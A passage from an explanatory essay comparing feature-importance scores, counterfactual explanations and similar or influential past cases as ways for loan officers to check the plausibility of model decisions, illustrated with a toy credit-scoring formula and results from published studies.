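In *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) prefer counterfactual explanations for this reason. They define one as a set of inputs, with none unnecessary, that would reverse the decision if the bank replaced them with chosen values, such as averages. If the loan officer uses the reference applicant's values, the only such set is years in the job. Four years would give the applicant a score of 10. Replacing her income, her missed payment or both would leave her below 8.

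They illustrate the problem with a system that has three yes-or-no inputs (1 or 0) and acts on any score of at least 1:

score = A + B + 10 × A × C + 10 × B × C

When all three inputs are 1, the score is 22. Relative to a reference case of all zeros, the Shapley values are 6 for A, 6 for B and 10 for C. C has the largest value but can't affect the decision, because it adds points only if A or B is present, and either of those already brings the score to 1.

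Applying Shapley's rule to the decision itself, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, correctly gives C a score of 0. But the scores don't show whether reversing the decision requires removing both A and B or just one of them. A and B get 0.5 each in the original system, where both must be removed. They also get 0.5 each in a system that requires both of them, where removing either one reverses the decision.

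Fernández-Loría and colleagues found the same ambiguity in real loan data. They took 71,938 loans from the US lending platform Lending Club and trained a model to predict default. They then simulated a lender that refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 23%. For one refused applicant, they allowed only the loan amount and income to vary. SHAP gave each a weight of 0.5, and changing either to the average would have secured the loan. If the cutoff had been 2.5 percentage points stricter, she would have needed both changes, but the weights would still have been 0.5 each.

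SHAP identified the same most important features for this applicant and another when all inputs were considered. But one applicant had 6 counterfactual explanations and the other had 15, and the only explanation they shared was that the loan amount was too large.

Their second study used the Facebook Likes of 587,745 people to decide who should see an advertisement meant for the over-50s. They ran SHAP five times on one 34-year-old whom the system had targeted, and Paul McCartney's page was the only one in the top three every time. The results became stable when they increased the sample eightfold. A search for counterfactual explanations took a tenth of a second and found, for example, that the system would not have targeted this user without the Like for Paul McCartney.

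This study is weaker evidence against feature importance than it seems, because the instability came from estimating contributions to a yes-or-no decision by sampling. The underlying model was a logistic regression, whose log odds are a weighted sum. If we treat the pages as independent, the bank's simple multiplication would give stable contributions to the score.

In the third study, a charity decided which households to write to by multiplying the predicted chance of a donation by its predicted size. For one household, the average size of past gifts had a negative SHAP value in the model that predicted the amount, yet it appeared in all six counterfactual explanations for why the charity wrote to that household. Separate SHAP values for each model could not show which features had led the charity to write.

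### What a defender of feature importance can answer

Fernández-Loría and colleagues concede that SHAP was not designed to explain decisions. They compare only the content of the explanations and leave how people interpret them to future research.

For the loan formula, the bank can solve part of the problem by printing the pass mark next to the contributions. An officer who knows the applicant is 4 points short can see that removing a contribution of −3 would not be enough to pass. This arithmetic fails when inputs interact, because the effect of correcting one fact then depends on the others.

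Albini and colleagues, who work at J.P. Morgan, try to fix the method. They accept that ordinary Shapley values can't obviously be read as advice on what to change. Their version measures each input's contribution by comparing the rejected applicant with similar applicants who were accepted, and adds an arrow to show whether the input should go up or down. On three public datasets, it was better than other versions of SHAP at identifying changes that would reverse a decision, although by a measure they devised themselves.

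The law can also require lenders to give the factors behind the score. According to Sudjianto and Burakov, the official guidance on US credit rules describes two ways to select reasons for a refusal. The lender can compare the applicant with people at or just above the pass mark, or with all applicants. Both methods are similar to feature importance.

The best defence of feature importance, at least for a plausibility check, is that a counterfactual explanation can leave out a fact the officer should check. In the loan example, that explanation includes only years in the job. Suppose the missed payment is a clerical error and the applicant has really been in the job for two years. Correcting the years alone gives a score of 6, and correcting the payment alone gives 7, but correcting both gives 9 and she gets the loan. Feature importance lists the missed payment at −3, so an officer working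 through the list would check it, while an officer who saw only the counterfactual explanation would have no reason to.

Once the loan officer has found an error, they can see its effect by running the model again with the inputs changed to two years and no missed payments, then reading the new score. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this method, which is a better guide to the effect than either kind of explanation.

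## Are similar past decisions specific enough to the decision at hand?

Fresz and colleagues give two reasons for preferring feature importance to past cases. The first is that past cases are not specific enough to the decision. Fresz and colleagues don't say what would count as specific enough, but a reasonable minimum is that the explanation should change when the decision changes. Similar past cases can fail this test even with the bank's simple formula.

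### Two applicants with the same neighbours

Suppose the two past applicants most similar to our rejected applicant both had two years in the job and one missed payment. One earned €40,000 and scored 5, and the other earned €60,000 and scored 7, so the bank rejected both. Each differs from her by one unit of income and one year in the job, so both are at distance √2 from her.

A second applicant also earns €50,000 and has missed one payment, but she has been in her job for three years. She scores 8 and gets the loan. The same two past applicants are also √2 away from her, so an officer who looked up the nearest cases would get the same list for both women. The list seems to support the rejection and to count against the approval. The officer couldn't tell from it that two extra years in the job changed the decision.

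Feature importance does separate the two applicants. These are their contributions relative to the same reference applicant as before, who scores 12:

| Input | Rejected applicant | Approved applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Income | +1 | +1 |
| Years in the job | −6 | −2 |
| Missed payments | −3 | −3 |
| Total | −8 | −4 |

The officer still needs to know the pass mark to tell that a score 4 points below the reference applicant's passes and a score 8 points below it fails.

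The example depends on the bank having few records. If it also had records of similar people with one year or four years in the job, the two women would have different neighbours. Real banks have many more records, but each record also contains more inputs. Ten inputs with only three possible values each make 59,049 combinations, so a bank with 20,000 records cannot have a match for every possible applicant. Feature importance doesn't have this problem because the bank calculates it from the applicant's own data, but it therefore leaves out how the bank treated anyone else.

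### Dodge's objections to similar cases

Dodge (2022) argues in *Position* that developers should not use similar cases to explain a model unless the model decides by comparing cases. Some of his reasons concern privacy or how people react to these explanations, and four others concern whether similar cases can explain a particular decision.

Neighbours do not show where the decision boundary runs, the line between the cases a model approves and those it rejects. A difference of the same size can therefore change the decision for one applicant but not for another. Nobody within a distance of 1 from our rejected applicant could reach the pass mark, because a difference of that size adds fewer than 4 points to her score. At the same distance from the approved applicant, someone with one year less in the job would score 6 and fail.

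This objection is correct, but it also applies to feature importance, since the contributions stay the same wherever the pass mark is. Dodge's alternatives include a "sensitivity" explanation, which changes one input at a time and reports whether the decision flips. That is a simple counterfactual explanation, so his point about the boundary favours counterfactuals more than feature importance. The objection also applies to influential cases, which helped to set the boundary but don't show a reader where it is.

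Distance is also less meaningful when the file lacks relevant facts. Suppose our rejected applicant has €80,000 in savings, which the bank doesn't record. A past applicant with the same income, job tenure and missed payments but no savings would look like a perfect match. If the bank recorded savings in units of €10,000, the distance between them would be 8. Dodge contrasts this with chess, where the board contains everything relevant and similar positions tend to call for similar moves.

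He accepts that missing facts probably harm every kind of explanation, but expects similar cases to suffer most. That seems right, because the bank presents a similar case as someone like the applicant, and the missing fact can make this untrue. Feature importance and influence can still be accurate, because they describe the model, which had no data on the savings either. But the officer wouldn't learn about the savings from them.

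Dodge's most serious objection is that a list of neighbours is a sound explanation only for models that classify a new case by its nearest neighbours. Such models are uncommon. He estimates from a 2021 survey by Kaggle, a machine-learning competition website, that they accounted for at most 3.3% of entries. For other models, "we rejected you because similar applicants defaulted" describes a process that didn't take place. The bank could avoid the falsehood by dropping the "because" and offering the cases as background, but then the cases would no longer explain the decision.

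This objection mostly doesn't apply to influential cases, because influence measures a record's effect on the model regardless of how the model works. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) notes that a record's influence can depend on the model's architecture, the training method and even the random seed.

Finally, similar cases can contradict the decision, as they did for the approved applicant. Dodge reports that this happened for 16% of the test cases in an earlier study of reoffending predictions, and he considers it a failure of the explanation. In a plausibility check it could be useful, because an officer should want to know if similar people got a different result. But it can also be a false alarm. The bank applied its formula correctly to both applicants and both past cases, but the officer would still look for an error because of the list. Lists of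 influential cases can look just as contradictory, since a picture of a dog can help a model recognise a fish.

### When the same influential records appear for everyone

Influential cases can also fail to be specific to the decision at hand. In the earlier borrower example, the predicted loss was θ times the number of missed payments. Each past borrower can affect a prediction only through θ, so the officer would see the borrower with four missed payments at the top of the list for every applicant who has missed a payment. Leaving him out reverses the rejection of an applicant with one missed payment, but the bank would still reject an applicant with two, because her predicted loss would be €2,000, above the €1,500 limit.

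Models with more parameters can produce more varied lists of training examples, but the same examples still come up for many different decisions. Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, trained a logistic regression on handwritten digits and found the most helpful training image for each of 10,000 test images. Only 2,704 different training images came up. The model gave the correct labels of these images an average probability of 0.17, so it got most of them wrong.

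In the formula for influence, H⁻¹∇L(z) is the shift in the parameters that a record causes. This shift is usually large for a record that the model fits badly, and it affects the output for nearly every case.

Barshan and colleagues therefore proposed relative influence. They ask which record would change the output most if no record could shift the parameters by more than a fixed small amount. The answer is the record with the largest value, ignoring the sign, of:

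relative influence = gᵀH⁻¹∇L(z) / ‖H⁻¹∇L(z)‖

The denominator is the length of the shift, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Dividing by it leaves only the shift's direction.

Suppose a model multiplies each of two inputs by a separate parameter and adds the results. Applicant A has the inputs 1 and 0, and applicant B has 0 and 1. An unusual record shifts the first parameter by 3 and the second by 4, while two ordinary records each shift one parameter by 1.

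| Record | Shift | Influence on A | Influence on B | Relative influence on A | Relative influence on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual | (3, 4) | 3 | 4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Ordinary, first | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ordinary, second | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Plain influence puts the unusual record first for both applicants, whereas relative influence puts a different ordinary record first for each.

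On the digits, relative influence raised the number of different top images from 2,704 to 8,582. Barshan and colleagues also tested it on a neural network that classifies surnames by language. For the Russian name Vasyukov, plain influence returned Russian names that the network had misclassified as Japanese, such as Nasikan and Bakai. Relative influence returned Gasyukov, Haryukov and other names ending in "kov", which suggest a pattern the network may have used.

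Barshan and colleagues measured how much influence they gave up by using relative influence. They removed the top image for each of 100 test digits and retrained the model. Removing the images chosen by relative influence changed the error on the test digit by 0.0084 on average, compared with 0.0106 for plain influence and 0.0048 for the nearest neighbour. The first two figures are close given their margins of error, but removing the images chosen by relative influence shifted the model's parameters only about a tenth as much as removing those chosen by plain influence. The study did not test whether people find these cases more useful.

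However, discarding the size of the shift can hide important information. The borrower model has only one parameter, so all three past borrowers would get relative influences of the same size, and the officer would no longer see that one of them was responsible for the rejection.

Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues (2024), in *The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers*, found a similar cost. They planted rules in a collection of text messages, for example that every message in French is spam, and checked that the model had learned them. An explanation for a French message should then list other French messages. They also measured how specific the explanations were for pictures of dogs and fish. These are the results with two training cases per explanation:

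| Method | Similarity to the case explained | Overlap between explanations | Listed cases that the planted rule covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.50 | 0.14 | 76% |
| Datamodels | 0.55 | 0.04 | 70% |
| Relative influence | 0.74 | 0.02 | 20% |

Relative influence gave the most specific explanations, but they usually failed to reveal the rule. The messages that reveal an odd rule are hard for the model to fit, so relative influence ranks them lower. This is a serious drawback for a plausibility check, because odd rules are what the officer should find. Datamodels reduced the overlap without losing much accuracy, so an explanation can be specific and still reveal the rule. But the cases they selected were hardly more similar to the one explained, and the method requires training many models.

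Later methods deal with unusual records in other ways. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, score a group of records by how much more uncertain the model would be about the present case without them. A record then gets credit for reducing that uncertainty, not for having a wrong label. For language models, *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) describes a method that compares only the directions of gradients, so that long answers don't dominate just because of their size.

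### Tests of similarity measures

Developers can also make similar cases more specific to the model by changing how they measure similarity. Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, compared 14 measures on images, texts and tables of data. They used three tests, which they regard as minimum requirements:

- **Model randomization:** the ranking of training cases should change if an untrained model with random parameters replaces the trained one.
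- **Identical class:** the top case should belong to the class that the model predicted.
- **Identical subclass:** if the researchers merge the original classes into two random groups and train the model on those, the top case should still come from the same original class.

| How the method chooses the top case | Model randomization | Identical class | Identical subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between inputs | Failed | 62% | 64% |
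| Distance in the last hidden layer | Passed | 88% | 63% |
| Influence functions | Passed | 37% | 31% |
| Relative influence | Passed | 78% | 66% |
| Gradient cosine | Passed | 100% (rounded) | 75% |

*Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (2024) also uses these tests, and calculates that a case chosen at random from ten equally common classes would pass each of the last two about 10% of the time.

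The failure of plain input distance confirms Dodge's objection, since this measure lists the same similar cases whatever the model does. But distance in the last hidden layer does depend on the model, because it compares the values a neural network computes just before its output. Dodge's advice to avoid similar cases for nearly all models therefore seems too strict.

The closest equivalent for the bank's formula is the difference between two scores. By this measure, the past applicant who scored 5 is closest to our rejected applicant, and the one who scored 7 is closest to the approved applicant. The two women now get different lists. However, a man who earned €100,000, had just started a job and had missed two payments would also score 4. The measure would treat him as identical to our rejected applicant, although all three of his inputs differ from hers.

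Gradient cosine did best on both class tests. It compares the direction of the two cases' loss gradients and ignores their size. Hanawa and colleagues recommend it, but its near-perfect result on the identical class test is less reassuring for a plausibility check. They show that for logistic regression, gradient cosine is the similarity of the two cases' inputs multiplied by the similarity of the model's errors on them. If the only outcomes are approval and rejection, the similarity of the errors is always 1 when the outcomes match and −1 when they differ. So as long as no input is negative, the top-ranked case will agree with the model's decision even when the decision is wrong.

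The choice among the agreeing cases then depends only on their inputs. Two models trained on the same records could reject an applicant for different reasons and still produce the same past case. Hanawa and colleagues designed the class tests to measure whether an explanation is plausible, not whether the decision is. If the case shown always agrees with the decision, an officer can't use it to catch an error.

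### Choosing cases from both sides of the boundary

In the loan example, one of the two past applicants explains the rejection much better than the other. The bank rejected the one who earned €60,000 even though she had a higher income than our rejected applicant, more time in the job and the same number of missed payments, so approving someone with a weaker file would be inconsistent. The applicant who earned €40,000 explains much less, because the bank might have rejected her for her lower income. Neither case supports approving the second woman, so choosing cases this way would no longer give her and our rejected applicant the same explanation.

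Cummins and Bridge's *KLEOR* (2006) looks for cases like this, which lie between the present case and the decision boundary. The method finds the nearest case on the other side of the boundary, then picks a case close to it that has the same outcome as the present case. If the nearest approved applicant earned €60,000, with three years in the job and one missed payment, the method would choose the rejected applicant who earned €60,000.

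Cummins and Bridge cite an earlier experiment in which an expert preferred a case nearer the decision boundary to the nearest neighbour in eight of nine comparisons. In the ninth, the nearest neighbour was identical to the case being explained. In their own study, 30 staff and students compared cases chosen by different versions of this approach, but they saw only correct predictions and judged which case was more convincing. The evidence therefore doesn't show that these cases would help anyone notice a wrong decision. Cummins and Bridge also warn that cases near the boundary are more likely to contain errors and may not be the cases the model used.

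Cunningham and Nugent (2009) agree in *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation* that the nearest neighbour alone is often a poor explanation and that developers should choose cases for their usefulness.

AIDE, a method from Nematov and colleagues, combines a past case's influence with its closeness to the present case. It sorts influential cases into four groups by whether they support or oppose the prediction and whether they have the same label as the present case. An unusual record can still appear if it resembles the present case, so AIDE is less likely than relative influence to hide a relevant outlier.

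However, the groups AIDE shows depend on whether the user considers the prediction correct, wrong or ambiguous. If the user considers it correct, AIDE leaves out the opposing cases. An officer checking a prediction's plausibility doesn't yet know whether it is correct, so she should ask for all four groups.

A well-chosen pair of past cases can be specific. Suppose the bank's file contains two people who earned €50,000 and had missed one payment. The bank rejected the one with two years in the job and gave the loan to the one with three. The pair would show our applicant that time in the job can decide the outcome and how much of it she needs, which her feature contributions do not. The objection from Fresz and colleagues therefore holds for lists of nearest cases but not for past cases in general. Such a pair is hard to find in practice, because the more inputs a model uses, the less likely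 two people in the file are to differ in only one of them.

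## How much interpretation does each kind of explanation require?

Fresz and colleagues' second reason for preferring feature importance is that past cases require too much interpretation. A past case consists of facts and a result, so the officer has to infer the reason by comparing it with the present case. A table of contributions also requires interpretation. It seems to leave less to infer because it names the inputs that counted, but the officer still has to know what the numbers measure, which is harder than it looks.

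### Inferring the reason from past cases

Suppose the bank shows the officer two past applicants it rejected. Like our applicant, both had one year in the job and one missed payment. One earned €40,000 and the other €60,000. The officer can tell that an extra €10,000 of income would not have helped her. But he can't tell from these cases whether the bank objected to the short time in the job, the missed payment, or the two together.

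Two more cases settle the matter:

| Past applicant | Income | Years in the job | Missed payments | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | €40,000 | 1 | 1 | 3 | Rejected |
| Second | €60,000 | 1 | 1 | 5 | Rejected |
| Third | €50,000 | 3 | 1 | 8 | Approved |
| Fourth | €50,000 | 1 | 0 | 7 | Rejected |

The bank approved the third applicant, who differs from ours only in having two more years in the job. It rejected the fourth, who differs from ours only in having no missed payment. So the bank would have approved our applicant with two more years in the job, but not with a clean payment record alone.

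How much the officer has to infer therefore depends on which cases the bank chooses. By the plain distance used earlier, the third applicant is 2 away from ours and the other three are 1 away, so a list of the three nearest cases would leave out the third applicant, the only one approved.

An officer who generalises from all four cases can still reach a wrong conclusion. The cases fit a rule that the bank rejects everyone with less than three years in the job, but the formula would approve someone with one year in the job, no missed payments and an income of €60,000.

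Real files also contain many more facts. If a past case matches the present one on 18 of 20 inputs, any combination of those 18 could be the reason for a shared rejection, which makes 262,143 possibilities. The officer would have to pick one from experience, and might pick the reason they expected.

Influential cases require a further step of interpretation. In the borrower example, the man with four missed payments looked nothing like the new applicant. To see why he raised her predicted loss, the officer would have to know how the model fits its one parameter to all the past borrowers.

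### The choice of reference case

In the loan example, the contributions were +1 for income, −6 for years in the job and −3 for the missed payment. The reference applicant scored 12. The bank could instead use the third past applicant above, who only just reached the pass mark, as the reference.

| Input | Reference applicant with a score of 12 | Reference applicant with a score of 8 |
|---|---|---|
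| Income | +1 | 0 |
| Years in the job | −6 | −4 |
| Missed payments | −3 | 0 |
| Total | −8 | −4 |

Both columns are faithful to the formula. The missed payment has a value of zero in the second column because the new reference applicant had missed one too. An officer who took the zero to mean that the formula ignores missed payments would be wrong, and would see no reason to check whether the applicant under review really missed the payment.

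*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes contributions as answering why the model gave this output rather than the reference output. The officer therefore needs to know which reference output the bank used. If it is an average, it may be an output that no real case has. For example, if half of all applicants scored 2 and the other half scored 22, the average would be 12, and nobody would have scored near it.

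US lenders may compare a refused applicant either with people near the pass mark or with all applicants, and this choice can change the reasons she receives. If the average applicant resembled the first reference applicant, our applicant would get two reasons under one method and one under the other.

### Inputs that overlap

Contributions are harder to interpret when two inputs contain the same information. Kumar and colleagues show that adding a copy of one input can change the contributions of the others, even if the model's output stays the same for every real case.

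Under the bank's stricter rule, for example, an applicant loses 2 more points for having both a missed payment and less than two years in the job. Measured against the first reference applicant, years in the job got −7 and the missed payment −4. Suppose the file again holds matching records of the years from the applicant and her employer, and the bank uses the averaging definition, which treats knowing one record as knowing both.

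In a third of the orders that Shapley's rule averages over, the missed payment comes before both records and lowers the score by 3. In the other two thirds, it comes after at least one record and lowers the score by 5. Its average effect is −4.33, and the rule divides the rest equally between the two records.

| Input | Years recorded once | Years recorded twice |
|---|---|---|
| Income | +1 | +1 |
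| Years in the job, from the applicant | −7 | −3.33 |
| Years in the job, from the employer | | −3.33 |
| Missed payments | −4 | −4.33 |

The missed payment is now at the top of the list, although the bank would score every applicant exactly as before. An officer who knows that the two records are copies can add their importance values together, which puts the years back on top. When inputs overlap only partly, as income and savings do, it is less clear what to add.

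The bank can avoid this by filling in missing values independently, but that again produces artificial records that no applicant could have. Kumar and colleagues object that the model learned nothing about such records in training, yet its outputs for them affect the explanation. They cite an experiment in which Slack and colleagues built models that discriminated against real people but behaved fairly on the artificial records, so the resulting explanations looked harmless.

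When inputs overlap, retraining can also produce a model that relies on them differently. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, discuss a credit model that uses both income and the ratio of debt to income. Retraining it with a different random seed can change which of the two is more important. They prove that with overlapping inputs, no ranking can at once reflect each model, stay the same after retraining and rank every input without ties. They also report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

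The theorem concerns rankings that describe a model's behaviour over many cases, so it is not directly about one applicant's explanation. SHAP still correctly computes the Shapley values for each model, so an officer checking one decision can learn what this model did. But the officer can't conclude that income matters more than debt for repayment, because the next training run might reverse the order.

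### What a contribution implies about changing an input

A positive contribution doesn't mean that more of the input would raise the output. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model with a single input x that averages 0 and has a variance of 1:

output = 2 − (x − 1)²

The average output is 0. Someone with x = 1 gets 2, so x contributes +2. But 2 is the highest possible output, and raising x further would lower this person's output.

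The impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues shows how general this problem is. It rests on two assumptions:

1. The input can vary continuously around the applicant's value, and the reference cases include values outside the range that the officer is asking about.
2. The type of model is flexible enough to behave in any given way within that range and to follow straight lines with a bend outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

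Under these assumptions, any contribution is compatible with any model behaviour near the applicant. The contribution depends partly on how the model behaves around the reference cases, far from the applicant, and that can change while the behaviour near the applicant stays the same.

Suppose two banks give our applicant these scores for different lengths of time in the job, with her other facts unchanged:

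| Years in the job | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bank | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Second bank | 4 | 3 | 3 | 10 |

At both banks, her one year in the job contributes −6 to her score compared with someone who has four years and is otherwise the same. One more year would raise her score at the first bank and lower it at the second, but nobody could see this difference from the −6 alone.

Bilodeau and colleagues state the result as a limit on any rule that uses only the contributions to decide between two kinds of behaviour, such as a rising and a falling output:

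specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Here, specificity is the rule's worst-case chance of being right about models with the first behaviour, such as a falling output. Sensitivity is its worst-case chance of being right about models with the second, such as a rising output. If a rule is right at least 80% of the time for every model with a falling output, it is right at most 20% of the time for some model with a rising output. Tossing a coin is no worse by this standard, since it is right 50% of the time for both.

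Bilodeau and colleagues looked beyond this worst case. For a family of simple one-input curves with a randomly chosen coefficient, they prove that the sign of the contribution gives the wrong direction between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval, and explained 20 cases per network. SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost all of these experiments. On the simpler tabular datasets, LIME and methods based on the model's slope sometimes did much better, but not reliably.

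*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves a related result for functions whose inputs and outputs are all yes or no. For any number of inputs, some of these functions give an irrelevant input a higher Shapley value than a relevant one. The paper leaves the question of how often this happens in practice to future research.

Despite these results, an officer can still use contributions as a list of facts to verify. For this purpose, feature importance requires less interpretation than past cases, which leave the officer to work out which facts to look at. This seems to be the strongest version of Fresz and colleagues' claim. This advantage does not extend to judging whether correcting a fact would change the decision, and an officer cannot safely skip a fact because its contribution is near zero.

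People may also read more into feature importance scores than the scores measure. Kumar and colleagues point out that no standard procedure exists for turning Shapley values into a statement about a model, so readers rely on their own idea of what the values mean. They cite fieldwork by Passi and Jackson at a company where managers judged a model useful because its most important features matched their business intuition. When some features did not match, a data scientist reminded them that models use complicated mathematics and may reveal things people don't know. That may be true, but someone checking plausibility should still investigate an unexpected feature.

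### When methods disagree

Two faithful methods can explain the same decision differently. For the bank's original formula, LIME fitted to the raw inputs gives 1 for income, 2 for years in the job and −3 for missed payments. SHAP with the first reference applicant gives +1, −6 and −3 for the same inputs. LIME ranks missed payments first, while SHAP ranks years in the job first, with the opposite sign from LIME's.

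LIME's 2 and SHAP's −6 are both correct. LIME's 2 is the number of points each extra year adds, while SHAP's −6 is the change in our applicant's score from having three years fewer than the reference applicant. An officer who saw both lists without this information would probably think one was wrong.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation methods at work. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results disagreed. They cared mostly about whether the methods listed the same top inputs, in the same order and with the same signs. All but one thought the numbers from different methods were not comparable.

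Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into measures of agreement. For the top two inputs in the loan example, feature agreement is 1 because both methods list the years and the missed payment. Rank agreement is 0 because neither input has the same position in both lists. Sign agreement is 0.5 because only the missed payment has the same sign in both.

They then compared six methods on real data. One model was a neural network trained on COMPAS, a set of records about criminal defendants, with seven inputs for each defendant. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two methods' rankings of the inputs ran in opposite directions for some defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on the German Credit data, which describe 1,000 loan applicants with 20 inputs each. It was at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression, so it may be worst for the models that most need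 explaining. But these measures don't distinguish a mistake from a difference in what the methods calculate, as the loan example shows.

Tests of which method is more faithful also disagree. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that this is because "faithfulness" is incompletely specified. Each test is based on a particular reading of the explanation and checks whether the model's behaviour fits that reading. LIME's 2 would pass a test that changed the applicant's years by one and checked whether the score changed by the stated number, but SHAP's −6 would fail it. The results would be reversed if the test replaced her years with the reference applicant's.

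Recent benchmarks have not produced a clear winner either. In *AGOP-IxG*, Katakam (2026) trained neural networks on generated data with 20 inputs, of which only five or six affected the result. He then checked how many of the relevant inputs each method ranked at the top and how much importance it gave to the irrelevant ones.

| Rule behind the data | Relevant inputs at the top, SHAP | Relevant inputs at the top, LIME | Importance of irrelevant inputs, SHAP | Importance of irrelevant inputs, LIME |
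|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 80% | 92% | 16% | 17% |
| Nonlinear | 52% | 42% | 41% | 62% |
| With interactions | 48% | 37% | 50% | 63% |

These figures may exaggerate how badly both methods do on the harder tasks. Katakam judged the explanations against the rule that generated the data, not against what the networks had learned. On the two harder tasks, the networks fitted their training data perfectly but got only about 85% of new cases right, so they had probably learned to use some of the irrelevant inputs. A faithful explanation would then give those inputs some importance. Katakam, who works at the credit company Credit Karma, was also testing his own method, which gave the least importance to irrelevant inputs on all three tasks. *XAI-Units* (2025) instead tests explanations on handcrafted models, so the testers know what each model does.

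Other studies from 2026 suggest that the data matter at least as much as the method:

- *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) tested explanations across sets of similarly accurate models. SHAP and LIME both violated its faithfulness test at a rate of 6% on Californian house prices. On wine quality, the rates were 26% for SHAP and 20% for LIME.
- *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (2026) gives SHAP and LIME the same faithfulness score of 0.79 in one comparison, where a random ranking gets 0.58. In another, LIME gets 0.66, SHAP 0.62 and a random ranking 0.56, with overlapping margins of error.
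- *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) found LIME unreliable at the settings it tested, but found Kernel SHAP, the version of SHAP that works by sampling, the least robust of three methods.

A bank therefore can't choose a method once, based on a published benchmark, and assume it will be faithful to the bank's own model.

### Comparing several methods as a check

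As a remedy, Fresz and colleagues propose using several methods, which they describe as a plausibility check of the explanation itself. They accept that agreement between methods cannot guarantee correctness, and compare this to a human expert, whose real reasons may go beyond those the expert reports. They also accept that there is no established way to resolve disagreements between methods.

Agreement between two methods is stronger evidence if they are likely to make different mistakes. SHAP and LIME share an important weakness because both run the model on artificial records. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) notes that a biased model built to behave fairly on such records can escape detection by both methods. A director who consulted both would then see two harmless explanations and feel reassured.

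*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes making agreement between explanation methods one of the goals of training, so that developers can control how much the methods disagree. If a bank trained its model this way, agreement would partly reflect that goal and would be weaker evidence that the explanations are faithful to the model. Katakam goes further and calls agreement a circular test, since methods pass it by resembling one another. That seems too strong when the methods work in very different ways, but the warning against treating agreement as proof is fair.

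The director is in a more difficult position when explanations disagree. Fresz and colleagues want each explanation method to be consistent because non-experts cannot resolve differing explanations, but their remedy can still give a director explanations that differ.

Experts also lack a good way to resolve disagreements between explanations. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues asked data scientists and researchers how they do this at work. Of the 14 who had encountered such disagreements, seven used personal rules, such as choosing a favourite method, and five described no way of resolving them. The other two suggested measuring faithfulness or something similar. Later papers often combine the first two groups and report them as 86%, which is only 12 people.

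In the same study, 25 participants saw pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions and were asked which one they would rely on when the two disagreed. About a third of the reasons they gave were that one explanation fitted their intuition better. Choosing by intuition is a poor way to check plausibility. If one method shows that the loan decision depended on a strange font and the other that it depended on income, a director who follows intuition will discard the explanation that warns of a problem.

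In *AGREE*, Pirie, Wiratunga and colleagues (2023) propose merging the explanations from different methods. They convert each method's contributions to ranks and average the ranks, giving more weight to methods that align with the others. One version measures alignment by whether cases with similar explanations under one method also have similar explanations under another. Merging saves the reader from choosing between methods, but two methods with the same flaw could outweigh a third that is right. Pirie and colleagues evaluated the merged rankings by how well a nearest-neighbour predictor performed with them, which doesn't establish that the rankings describe the original model.

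Merging explanations can also make them less clear than they were separately. In the loan example, a simple average of LIME's and SHAP's ranks would rank the years and the missed payment equally. The merged ranking would show neither what an extra year adds nor what the applicant lost compared with the reference applicant.

It is more practical to use several methods and verify every fact that any of them ranks highly. The officer can run the model again to find out what a change would do. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, for a model with ten inputs whose output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs are enough to find out whether changing the inputs by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. The test never raises a false alarm and detects a real effect more than 90% of the time. That many runs is manageable for a small scoring model, but only someone with access to the model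 can do them. A director who receives only a score and a printed explanation from an outside supplier would have to ask the supplier to run the test.

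## Which kind helps people catch wrong decisions?

An explanation can be faithful to the model and specific to the case without helping the person who reads it. Researchers have to show people each kind of explanation and count the wrong decisions they catch to find out whether past cases or feature importance would help a loan officer more.

The purpose of a plausibility check is to catch errors, so the most useful measure is the share of the model's wrong outputs that people overrule. The total number of correct decisions can hide this. Suppose a bank's model is wrong about 20 of 100 applicants. An officer who accepts every output makes 80 correct decisions and catches no errors. A colleague who overrules the model on 10 of the 20 wrong outputs and 10 of the 80 right ones also makes 80 correct decisions, but she catches half of the errors. The cases the model got right show how often checking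 leads people to overrule a correct output.

### What people do when the model is wrong

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, compared the two kinds of explanation directly. Half of their 26 participants read profiles from US census data and judged whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. The other half read online biographies and chose each person's profession from five options. Everyone judged 16 cases twice, first alone and then with a model's prediction. Eight of the predictions came with a LIME explanation, and the other eight came with the two most similar training cases, each shown with the model's prediction and the true answer.

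| Task | Participants alone | With LIME | With similar cases | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% | 62.5% |
| Profession | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% | 62.5% |

Chen and colleagues also published the counts for right and wrong predictions. These are the totals for the two tasks together:

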